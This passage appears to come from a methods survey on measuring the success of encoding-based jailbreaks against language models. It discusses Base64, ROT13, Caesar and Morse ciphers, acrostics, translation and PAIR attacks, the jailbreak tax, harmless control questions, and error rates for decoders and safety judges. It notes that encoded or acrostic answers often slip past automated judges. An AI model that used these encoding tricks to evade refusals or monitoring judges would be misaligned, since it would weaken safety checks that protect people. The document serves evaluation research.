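The record must not contain the whole original text, because anyone could then reverse the edit by deleting everything else. Laban and colleagues therefore exclude edits that only add material to an unchanged original. The model can also make mistakes in the record. It would probably do badly at listing the positions of capitals in a long answer, since the models in Larni and colleagues' study were poor at locating text by character position.

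Without a record, even a perfectly consistent model cannot get a full score on a lossy rule. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) shows how to allow for this. Nineteen models turned numbers from 0 to 100 into words of probability, such as "possible", and then back into numbers. There are far fewer of these words than numbers, so some error is unavoidable. A model that used five words, each for an equal part of the scale, and always returned the middle of that part would still be off by 5 points on average.

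The researchers calculated the smallest possible error for each model's vocabulary. They also used a second reference point, an error of 25, which is the average error from ignoring the word and always answering 50. Four models, including GPT-5.4 nano, did no better than that. A round-trip score on a lossy transformation means little without both reference points.

### Translations and rewritten programs

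With ordinary language, researchers must also decide when two texts are close enough to count as a match. Hong, Yu and You (2025), in *ConsistencyChecker*, had eight models translate English paragraphs into French, German or Spanish and back, up to three times in a row. In a second task, the models rewrote a computer program and then changed it back. An automated test ran the old and new versions on the same 20 inputs and compared their outputs.

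After three round trips of translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 98.0 out of 100 for similarity of meaning and 68.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the scores show that a translation can keep most of its meaning while its wording changes considerably. On the programming task, where a small mistake can change every output, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.5 and the best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored 85.1.

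An average can also hide a case where most of the text is lost. When Qwen-2.5-7B translated one paragraph of about 290 tokens into French and back, only about 40 tokens remained. The same paragraph came back largely intact from German and Spanish.

Scores mostly fell with more round trips, but LLaMA-3.1-70B did better on programs after three than after two. Hong and colleagues suggest that it may have corrected bugs from an earlier step. Such a repair improves the program, but it also hides an error from the test. Suppose a model using a Caesar cipher mistakenly encodes "bread" as "euhdj" instead of "euhdg". A decoding program would return "breag", but the model may guess "bread" and pass the round trip. Laban and colleagues assume that such repairs are rare, but this is doubtful for ciphers, because the models that McCoy and colleagues tested often replaced unlikely words with likely ones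 as they decoded.

Round trips can still indicate quality. Hong and colleagues' scores for six models and two language pairs had correlations above 0.8 with established rankings of translation systems. But every model learns German from texts that other people can read, so it is unlikely to develop its own version of German. A model has no such texts to learn from when a tester has just described a new cipher in a prompt, so it may develop its own version of the cipher.

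### Two ways to pass without encoding correctly

A model passes every round trip if it returns the text unchanged both when told to encode it and when told to decode it, because the result matches the original. A model can also pass by using the wrong code consistently. The table shows both cases for the sentence "Keep the bread dry." when the tester has asked for the usual Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places.

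| What the model does | Coded text | The model's own decoding | The Caesar program's decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts by three, both ways | Nhhs wkh euhdg gub. | Keep the bread dry. | Keep the bread dry. |
| Changes nothing, both ways | Keep the bread dry. | Keep the bread dry. | Hbbm qeb yobxa aov. |
| Shifts by four, both ways | Oiit xli fvieh hvc. | Keep the bread dry. | Lffq uif csfbe esz. |
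| Encodes by three, decodes by four | Nhhs wkh euhdg gub. | Jddo sgd aqdzc cqx. | Keep the bread dry. |

The model that shifts by four places moves K to O when encoding and O back to K when decoding, so its two mistakes cancel. The program moves every letter back by only three places, so each one ends up one place too far along the alphabet, and K becomes L.

The same thing can happen with any transformation. If the model applies some other one-to-one rule p and also undoes it correctly, then

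B(E(s)) = p⁻¹(p(s)) = s

for every text s, whatever p is. The program returns f⁻¹(p(s)) instead, which for the Caesar cipher equals s only if p(s) = f(s). The table's last row has the opposite problem. There the model encodes perfectly and fails the round trip because it cannot read its own code, but the fixed decoder recovers the whole sentence.

A tester can catch a model that changes nothing by comparing the coded text with the original. Laban and colleagues went further and had GPT-5.4 check 12,409 editing steps. It judged that the models had attempted the edit at least partly in 93.8% of the steps, and only partly in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse than a full one, so the scores may be somewhat too high. Similarly, a model could encode only the first sentence of an answer and later restore the original easily.

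The four-place shift is harder to spot because the coded text looks correct. Maveli and colleagues' benchmark would count it as an error because it compares each encoding with the correct one. A plain round trip has no such check. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their scores whether an error occurred in the edit or in its reversal.

None of these studies measured how often models use a private variant of a code. Vague instructions seem a more likely cause of such variants than a miscounted alphabet. For example, the rule for prefix rotation doesn't specify whether a full stop belongs to the word. A model that interprets the rule the same way when encoding and decoding will pass its own round trip, even if the tester's program uses the other interpretation.

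### Errors that repeat

Research on factual questions suggests that running a model several times would often fail to expose a consistent mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers from the same model with some randomness, and they classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning.

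Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeated attempts cannot reveal.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that treats disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of error. They measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where chance is 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

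A second model helped because models seldom share these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. These were trivia and science questions, and the overlap may be larger for ciphers, where many models are biased toward the same familiar shifts. Still, the result is a reason to check a model's encoding with something other than that model. For a cipher, this can be a program, which does not have this bias.

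### Predictions for a fixed decoder

A pipeline with a fixed decoder works for an answer a if f⁻¹(E(a)) = a, where E(a) is the model's encoding of the answer and f⁻¹ is the decoder. The share of round trips that a model completes, decoding its own encoded answers, puts neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often this happens. A model with a private cipher could complete every round trip while the decoder recovered none of its answers. The decoder could also recover every answer from a model that fails all its round trips because it writes the code perfectly but cannot read it.

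Round trips have some predictive value when the tested model also serves as the decoder, because the pipeline then uses the same two steps. If a long document comes back with a tenth of its content missing, the model lost it while either editing or restoring, and a jailbreak tester should check whether long encoded answers also lose content. But GPT-5.4's 94% measures similarity of content after both steps, on tasks that involve sorting and merging rather than replacing letters, so it does not estimate how many encoded answers a program could read.

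Maveli and colleagues score encoding by comparing the model's output with the correct code, which is closer to what a tester needs. But their algorithms are harder than most ciphers, and their models are smaller than those companies now deploy. Both studies also used texts that the researchers supplied, not answers that the models wrote.

A tester who already runs round trips can learn more from them by saving the intermediate coded text and running the ordinary decoder on it. This takes almost no effort and would have exposed the four-place shift at the first sentence.

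## Does a failed attack show that the model is safe, or that it could not do the encoding?

A failed attack may mean that the model refused because of its safety training, or that it tried to answer but made mistakes in the encoding. Testers can estimate how often each happens by putting harmless questions through the same transformation and counting how many the model answers.

### Willingness and capability

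An attack yields usable help only when the model is willing, meaning it does not refuse the request, and capable, meaning it can give a correct, useful answer under the transformation.

| State of the model | Typical output | Judge that looks for usable help | Judge that looks for refusal phrases | Matched harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | A harmful answer in correct code | Success | Success | Answered |
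| Willing but unable | Garbled, empty or off-topic text | Failure | Success | Not answered |
| Unwilling but able | A refusal | Failure | Failure | Answered |
| Unwilling and unable | A refusal, or a garbled attempt at one | Failure | Failure, or success if the refusal is garbled | Not answered |

A judge that looks for usable help records a failed attack in three of the four cases. Only one of those, a refusal by a model that could have answered, is good evidence that safety training works on coded text. If the model could not read the request, its output is weak evidence of how it would respond to a request it could read.

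Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, kept these cases apart by reading the outputs themselves. They sorted them into refusals, harmful answers and "unclear" responses, in which the model had misunderstood the request or strayed from it. These are some of their results for 32 harmful requests:

| Code | Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 (request and answer) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
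| Base64 (request and answer) | GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| ROT13 (request only) | GPT-4 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| ROT13 (request only) | Claude v1.3 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

In Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers about a tenth as often as GPT-4 because it was less able to use the encoding, not because it was safer. Only three of its 32 responses were clear, and one of those was harmful. That proportion is close to GPT-4's 34%, but three responses are too few to measure a rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed a harmless question in Base64. Under a role-play attack in plain English, it gave harmful answers to 97% of the requests, compared with 75% for GPT-4.

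### Do jailbreaks make answers worse?

A model that can answer a plain question well may answer it badly under attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began to suspect this when they tried to reproduce earlier results. One study had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, but when they tried the attack themselves, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

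An ordinary jailbreak test can't show whether the attack reduced the model's capability, because a low score may also come from refusals. Souly and colleagues removed refusals from the picture in two experiments, each with the same 37 attacks:

- Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B with its safety training removed, answered 313 harmful requests under each attack. Dolphin was willing to answer anyway, so differences in the quality of its answers should reflect capability. An automated judge rated how specific and convincing they were.
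- GPT-4o, which has safety training, answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. These questions were harmless, so GPT-4o had no reason to refuse them.

Souly and colleagues also measured how often each attack avoided a refusal on three safety-trained models. In both experiments, the attacks that best avoided refusals tended to produce worse answers. The researchers noticed that attacks with unusual encodings often seemed to have this effect.

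The link between avoiding refusals and low-quality answers may be weaker than it looks, because refusals were counted by searching for standard phrases, which a nonsensical reply does not contain. If the model cannot read an attack, its nonsensical reply may therefore count as a non-refusal and also score badly on quality. With only 171 questions, a score near 80% also has a margin of error of about six points either way, so small differences between attacks could be due to chance.

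Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, either through instructions or through further training. Then they attacked the models and checked whether the answers were right. If B is the original model's accuracy and J is the attacked model's accuracy on the questions it answers, then

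jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

J leaves out refusals, so a model's unwillingness to answer does not count as a loss of capability. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, the tax was 91%, so accuracy fell to about 8%. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with sample dialogues, barely reduced accuracy.

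Unlike Souly and colleagues, they found no clear relation between how often an attack avoided refusals and how much it lowered accuracy. This could mean the phrase search produced part of the earlier pattern, but the two studies also used different sets of attacks.

The tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B and 70B versions. However, none of the eight attacks was a cipher (the closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili), so the study doesn't show whether the tax is smaller for larger models when they have to encode their answers. The scoring would also need to change for ciphers, because a response counted as an answer only if it was in the prescribed format. Unreadable text would drop out of J along with the refusals, which could hide most of the loss.

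Some attacks leave capability nearly intact. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested agents, which are models that use tools such as search and email, and paired each harmful task with a harmless one on the same topic. Under a fixed attack template, GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 89.9% on the harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% and 82%. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks a model does not refuse may be easier or harder than the rest. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same benchmark and also records refusals separately from task performance, so a low score without a refusal points to a capability problem.

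### Measurements on newer models

The loss is much smaller in recent, more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested the company's models on five sets of harmless biology problems using 28 attacks, 19 of which were ciphers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five sets.

| Model | Without an attack | Under attack |
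|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from one set, on DNA cloning, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets, it lost about three percentage points on average.

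Better decoding explains much of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that decoding a question successfully correlated strongly (0.79) with answering it correctly. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The stronger models lost almost no accuracy with leetspeak, Base64 or Morse code, but a cipher that hides letters in number sequences remained hard for all of them.

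This seems to contradict the Llama results, where larger models did no better. One likely reason is that most of Zhu and colleagues' attacks were ciphers, so a model that decodes better has an advantage. The Claude models also differ in more than size. But ciphers can't fully explain the result, because the stronger Claude models also lost little under the other attacks.

These figures probably overstate how well models can write encoded answers. The questions were multiple choice, and half of the ten prompting methods asked for the final letter in plain text in a separate message, so a model could score well without writing a long encoded answer.

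In a preliminary experiment, the researchers asked an agent to stay in code throughout a longer biology task. They used a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse, and decoded its final outputs before grading them. Over nine attacks, five of them ciphers, its score fell by an average of 40%. The drop was 1.7% with ROT13 and 60.7% with Morse code. But the agent kept slipping back into plain text. Between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns were in code, depending on the cipher, so how much its score would fall if it stayed in code the whole time is still unknown.

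Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in it. This is another reason to expect copying tests to overestimate how well a model answers questions in encoded text.

### A harmless control

A harmless control is an innocuous question put through the same transformation as the harmful request. If the harmful request calls for a six-step procedure with exact quantities, a good match would be a request for a six-step bread recipe with exact quantities. The tester uses the same code and instructions for both requests, then decodes both answers in the same way.

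If the decoded recipe is usable, the model can probably write similar answers in that code. If the recipe is garbled, a failure on the harmful request is weak evidence that the model is safe. If the model refuses to give the recipe, the attack's wording or the code may be causing refusals. Wei and colleagues saw this with Claude v1.3. Under role-play attacks, it refused even a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn".

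That question needed only a one-word answer, so it would be a weak control for a long procedure. AgentHarm's pairs are closer matches. One harmful task involves ordering a forged passport by email, and its harmless partner involves reporting a lost one by email.

Nikolić and colleagues used a different control. They reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous things, then reworded them again to mention unicorns, potions and other harmless oddities. They kept a dangerous version only if the model solved the unicorn version, to avoid keeping problems that strange wording alone made too hard. Under attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the dangerous versions fell by as much as 26%. But the model answered the unicorn versions without an attack, and unless those are attacked too, we can't tell whether the attack would reduce accuracy on harmless problems just as much.

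### The success rate among feasible requests

With matched controls, a tester can estimate how often the model helps when it is able to. Suppose that 20 of 100 harmful requests yield usable answers, and that the model can answer 40 of 100 matched harmless questions under the same transformation. A usable harmful answer requires the model to be both able and willing:

P(usable answer) = P(able) × P(willing, given able)

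The controls suggest that P(able) is 0.40. The rate among feasible requests is therefore

P(willing, given able) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

The model gave harmful help in about half the cases where it could. This conditional success rate is much less reassuring than the raw rate of 20%.

The calculation assumes that the harmful and harmless questions are equally difficult. If the model could have answered only 30 of the harmful requests in code, the conditional rate would be 67%. If it could have answered 60, the rate would be 33%.

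The assumption can fail because harmful requests may be harder than the controls. Their answers may need to be longer or contain more rare names and unusual quantities, which makes encoding errors more likely. Developers may also have removed some dangerous material from the training data, in which case the model couldn't answer even in plain English. Either difference would make the true conditional rate higher than the estimate.

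Refusals of harmless questions have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose the model refused 10 of the 60 unanswered controls but could have answered them. Then 50 of the 100 questions were feasible instead of 40, and the conditional rate falls from 50% to 40%.

A control should use the same standard of usefulness as the harmful test. A tester who accepts a rough harmful answer but demands a perfect bread recipe will underestimate what the model can do. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that GPT models grasped the pattern of the Atbash cipher but often got the exact text wrong. It argues that partial understanding can be enough to expose a model to attacks, so scores for approximate decoding are more relevant to safety than scores for exact matches.

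If the model gave usable answers to 45 harmful requests but only 40 controls, the formula would return 113%. A true rate can't exceed 100%, so this result would suggest that the controls were badly matched to the harmful requests, though with small samples it can also happen by chance. The estimate of 50% is also rough. If the two sets of 100 are independent random samples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 79%.

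### Comparing models over time

A model that gets better at encoding can have a higher success rate even if it refuses more often. The figures below are invented:

| | Requests it can answer in code | Helps when able | Raw success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Newer model | 90% | 30% | 27% |

The newer model is more likely to refuse a request it could answer, yet the raw success rate of attacks on it is almost three times as high. Someone who saw only the raw rates might conclude that its safety training had got worse. Raw rates can also make a small model seem safer than a large one from the same year, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

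Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable, and this condition applies here. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing raw rates can support a claim about how much usable help each model gave under the same attack, but not a claim about which model has the better safety training.

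Conditional rates may not be comparable between models either, because each model's rate covers only the requests that model could answer. The older model in the table may handle only short answers, while the newer one also handles long procedures. If models refuse long procedures more often than short answers, the newer model will have a lower conditional rate even with identical safety training. A fairer comparison would use only the types of request for which both models pass the controls.

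Wei and colleagues expected models to develop new weaknesses as they became more capable. In 2023, they noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13 but that a later model might. The Claude results show that models have since become much better at reading codes, but tests on harmless biology problems can't show whether safety training has kept up.

### The case for the unadjusted rate

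The reason a model failed to give a harmful answer makes no difference to present risk. Souly and colleagues score answers on this basis, giving zero both to refusals and to answers with no specific or convincing information, which they call "just as useless as a refusal". If an attack produced usable help for 20 of 100 requests, the right success rate is 20%, and reporting only the 50% would exaggerate the immediate danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no harmful help in Base64, whatever the reason.

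This argument is sound, but it applies only to the model, code and prompt in the test. An attacker can switch to a code that the model writes better, or word the prompt differently. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting for each attack and found no method was best in more than about a fifth of cases. They advise developers not to rely on capability loss in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

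The conditional rate shows how much of the apparent safety depends on poor encoding. In the example, if the next version could encode answers to all 100 requests and complied at the same rate, the raw success rate would rise from 20% to 50% with no change in safety training. The conditional rate is not a forecast, however, because new training can change how often a model refuses.

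## How do decoding failures change the measured success rate?

Decoding failures lower the measured success rate because they turn some harmful answers into text that a judge rates as harmless. Judge errors can raise the rate by counting failed jailbreaks as successes. The net effect depends largely on how often the model actually gives harmful help.

### A formula for the measured rate

The formula for judge error that Chouldechova and colleagues give assumes that the judge reads what the model wrote. With a decoder in between, the measured rate m depends on four quantities:

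- t, the true rate, is the share of requests for which the model gives a harmful and useful answer.
- d, the decoding rate, is the share of those answers that the decoder recovers.
- s, the judge's sensitivity, is the share of recovered harmful answers that the judge labels as successes.
- f, the false-positive rate, is the share of everything else that the judge labels as successes. This includes refusals, useless answers and harmful answers that came out of the decoder garbled.

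A harmful answer that decodes correctly has a chance s of counting as a success. A harmful answer that doesn't decode has a chance f, and so does any answer that was never harmful. Adding these up gives

m = t[ds + (1 − d)f] + (1 − t)f

Suppose that t = 0.40, d = 0.60, s = 0.90 and f = 0.05. For 100 requests, the expected numbers are:

| Outcome | Requests | Successes the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
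| Harmful answer, decoded | 24 | 21.6 |
| Harmful answer, not decoded | 16 | 0.8 |
| No harmful answer | 60 | 3.0 |
| Total | 100 | 25.4 |

The test reports 25.4% when the true rate is 40%. Most of the gap comes from the 16 harmful answers that the decoder lost.

If a model almost always refuses (t = 0.02) and the judge is worse (f = 0.15), the judge correctly finds about one harmful answer in 100 requests and adds almost 15 false alarms. The measured rate is then 15.9%, nearly eight times the true rate, even though the decoder still loses 40% of the harmful answers.

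The formula is easier to read in a shorter form:

m = f + td(s − f)

A model that never gives harmful help still gets a measured rate of f. Each additional percentage point of true success adds only d(s − f) points to the measured rate, or 0.51 points in the first example. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate t equals f / (1 − d(s − f)), which is about 10% with the first example's values. The test overstates true rates below that level and understates those above it. With perfect decoding and the same judge, the errors would cancel at 33%.

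The result also depends on which failures the tester counts in d. An answer encoded so badly that nobody could read it gives no useful help, so it doesn't belong in t. The decoding rate should therefore cover only answers that a reader who knew the code could have recovered. A tester who also counts the model's encoding errors as decoding failures will estimate how often the model tried to help, which may be well above how often it gave useful help.

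### Solving for the true rate

If the tester knows d, s and f, the formula can be turned round:

t = (m − f) / (d(s − f))

The first example gives (0.254 − 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.85) = 0.40, as it should. In practice, the tester has only estimates of the three inputs, and errors in them can change the result a great deal. The table starts from the same measured rate of 25.4% and changes one assumption at a time.

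| Assumption | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| All values correct | 40% |
| Decoding rate of 80% instead of 60% | 30% |
| Perfect decoding | 24% |
| False-positive rate of 10% instead of 5% | 32% |
| Sensitivity of 70% instead of 90% | 52% |

When the true rate is low, the result depends mostly on f. In the second example, a tester who believed f was 10% instead of 15% would estimate a true rate of 12% instead of 2%, and one who believed it was 17% would get a negative rate. For the MLCommons benchmark, the judge's published error rates would give a true rate of minus 42% even with perfect decoding, because the labelled sample doesn't represent the answers in the full run.

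The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 25.4% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 widens this to about 17 points, so the true rate could lie anywhere from 23% to 57%. If the decoder recovered only 10% of harmful answers, the margin would be about 64 points, and we would learn almost nothing about the model from the test. Uncertainty about d, s and f widens these ranges further.

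Using a single f for all other answers is a simplification, because a judge may treat garbled text differently from a refusal. If g is the false-positive rate on garbled text, then

m = tds + t(1 − d)g + (1 − t)f

A keyword judge finds no refusal phrase in garbled text, so its g is close to 1. In the first example, g = 1 would raise the measured rate to 40.6%, almost exactly the true rate, but only by luck. If 30 of the 60 requests without a harmful answer had produced useless gibberish instead of a refusal, the keyword judge would count those too, and the measured rate would rise to 69%.

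Another correction uses the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that are real. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people read answers that an automated judge had flagged, then multiplied success rates by the precision they found. In the first example, 21.6 of the 25.4 reported successes are real, so the precision is 85% and the corrected rate is 21.6%. This removes the false alarms but doesn't restore any harmful answers that the decoder or judge missed. In symbols,

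m × precision = tds

and the tester still has to divide by ds to get t.

Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels, all for answers that the judge had already flagged. They left out unflagged answers because most failed attacks are plain refusals, and labelling those would waste the labellers' time. A jailbreak test with encoded answers needs labels for unflagged answers too, because most answers lost in decoding go unflagged.

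Their figures for precision are inconsistent. They count 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers among those flagged, but report 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. They also report that answers become rarer toward the harmful end of their five-point scale, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, more than three-quarters of the flagged answers were false alarms.

### Answers that return nothing

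When the decoder returns no text at all, the tester can count the answer as safe, leave it out or count it as unsafe. Each choice is right under some conditions, as three invented cases of 100 requests show. In each case, the judge is assumed to make no mistakes, which isolates the effect of the choice.

| Case | True rate | Counted as safe | Left out | Counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 harmful answers in code, of which 24 decode; 60 refusals in plain English | 40% | 24% | 29% | 40% |
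| 40 harmful answers in code, of which 24 decode; 60 refusals in code, of which 36 decode | 40% | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| 20 harmful answers in code, all of which decode; 20 refusals in plain English; 60 attempts with no usable content | 20% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Leaving out undecodable answers gives the right success rate only when harmful and harmless answers fail to decode equally often. This is doubtful if the model refuses in plain English, because then only its attempts to help can fail to decode. A model may also encode short refusals more accurately than long answers.

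Counting every undecodable answer as safe gives the lowest possible success rate, and counting every one as unsafe gives the highest. With a perfect judge, the true rate lies between them. In the third case, the range runs from 20% to 80%, so the true rate remains very uncertain until someone finds out what the 60 unreadable attempts contained.

How a tester counts invalid answers can matter just as much with real data. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares how GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers from Llama 3 8B in ten languages. The judges could label each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Neither judge marked any English answer invalid, but in Swahili GPT-4o labeled 88 answers safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The Swahili unsafe rate is 41% if the tester counts invalid answers as safe, and 59% if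 the tester leaves them out.

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked fewer Swahili answers invalid. The unsafe rate based on its labels was 42% when invalid answers were counted as safe and 55% when they were excluded. The two judges' rates are nearly equal under the first rule and differ by about five percentage points under the second, mainly because the judges disagree about which answers are invalid. These answers were in ordinary languages, but researchers testing encoded answers must also choose whether to count invalid answers as safe or exclude them.

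Encoded answers may be especially hard to label. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 answers from four large open models to risky questions in Chinese. The set includes plain questions and 21 transformations of them. Each answer was labeled safe, unsafe or disputed. The two transformations that involve encodings, one in the request and one in the answer, account for less than a tenth of the answers but 365 of the 465 disputed labels.

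When the models had to encode their answers, 187 answers were unsafe, 1,750 safe and 215 disputed. Yang and colleagues leave out the disputed answers, which gives an unsafe rate of 9.7%. Counting them all as unsafe would give 18.7%. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the encodings caused so many disputes, so it is unclear whether the labellers couldn't read the answers or disagreed about what they had read.

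### Judge errors on transformed answers

Yang and colleagues also ran seven automated judges on the answers to transformed requests. About 20% of these answers were unsafe according to the reference labels. The table shows five of the judges. Its last column gives the share of answers that each judge would label unsafe, calculated from its published error rates with the formula for judge error.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Unsafe rate it would report |
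|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 64% |

The same answers could therefore produce a success rate of 7% or 64%, depending on the judge. YuFeng-XGuard comes closest to the right total, partly because its errors cancel out. It misses more than a third of the unsafe answers, and about 44% of the answers it flags are safe.

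Another judge, Qwen3Guard, can label an answer as disputed. With this judge, the measured success rate would be about 15% if the tester counted disputed answers as safe and 24% if they were counted as unsafe.

The results for acrostics come close to a test of judges on undecoded text, because the judges received the answers as the models wrote them. In an acrostic, the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. When a request told the model to write lines around a hidden phrase, about 70% of the answers were unsafe. The judges detected between 0.7% and 13.8% of those unsafe answers, so even the most sensitive judge would have detected unsafe content in less than 10% of all the answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading the harmful words over several lines hides the patterns that judges detect, but they didn't test this explanation.

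Judges can also flag safe answers as harmful when the text is unusual. For transformations that cut the request into numbered fragments for the model to put together, the median judge flagged 42% of the safe answers. The judge reads the request as well as the answer, so a suspicious request may have led it to flag a harmless reply.

The reference labels may also contain errors. Three language models labelled each answer, and a fourth settled disagreements. Human experts checked between 20% and 80% of the answers, depending on how much the models disagreed. If all the models misread an encoded answer in the same way, there was a good chance that the mistake stayed in the data.

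*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, by the independent researcher Yujie Mu, compares six judges on answers that people had labelled. Five of the six rely on a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five, so that differences between them would come from the method. The study, published in September 2026, uses two sets of English answers:

- JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models under five attacks, and it includes refusals.
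- JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It leaves out refusals, and people labelled only 73 of its answers as successful jailbreaks. Two of the attacks, CodeChameleon and CodeAttack, wrap the request in program code.

The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each one. The results that Mu gives in the text are:

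| Judge | Set | Accuracy | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | JailbreakQR | 92.3% | Not given in the text | 5.8% |
| JADES | JailMeter-Eva | 95.2% | Not given in the text | 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | JailbreakQR | 89.5% | Not given in the text | Not given in the text |
| StrongREJECT rubric | JailMeter-Eva | 93.0% | Not given in the text | Not given in the text |
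| HarmBench classifier | JailbreakQR | 88.3% | Not given in the text | Not given in the text |
| JailbreakBench prompt | JailMeter-Eva | 85.5% | 64.7% | About 12% (calculated) |

The JailbreakBench prompt, which has a model give a single overall verdict, shows why accuracy can mislead. Its published scores imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes, missed 18 and added 30 false alarms. The measured success rate would be 25.8%, close to the true 22.1%, even though more than a third of the reported successes are wrong.

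The same judge would be much less precise on a model that rarely gives harmful help. If only 2% of the answers were real successes and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would label about 13% of answers as successes, and only about one in nine of those would be real. Precision therefore depends on the test as well as the judge, so a tester can't apply one study's precision to another.

Mu doesn't report separate error rates for the two attacks that use program code, so the error rate on code-wrapped answers could be higher than the overall figures. Each data set also comes from a team that developed one of the six judges, so its labels and that judge may be based on the same definition of success. The same team made JADES and JailbreakQR, but JADES also did best on the other data set, which makes the shared origin a less likely explanation for its lead.

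None of these studies takes answers with known labels, damages them as a faulty decoder would, and measures how the judge's verdicts change. So the error rates above are only rough guides to s and f when answers are partly decoded.

### Translations mistaken for harmful answers

In the translation test that Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026, three judges gave very different success rates. The software that translated the answers back into English did much the same job as a decoder. The three target models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, were all small and no longer new.

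| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Success rate | Rank among eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 144 | 96.0% | First |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 94 | 62.7% | First |
| Rubric judge | 4 | 2.7% | Last |

Part of the difference comes from the definition of success, since the keyword rule looks only for refusals. The rubric judge was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the written instructions from StrongREJECT. Those instructions tell it to treat an answer as a refusal if nothing in it is relevant to the request. Other answers get a rating from 1 to 5 for how specific they are and another for how convincing they are, and the judge combines the two:

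score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. An answer with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and passes.

With such a threshold, partial decoding can turn a success into a failure. Suppose the judge would rate a complete set of instructions 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, which gives 0.875. If the decoder garbles the quantities and the ratings drop to 3 and 2, the score for the same answer falls to 0.375. The formula misses such cases because its single decoding rate counts every answer as either recovered or lost.

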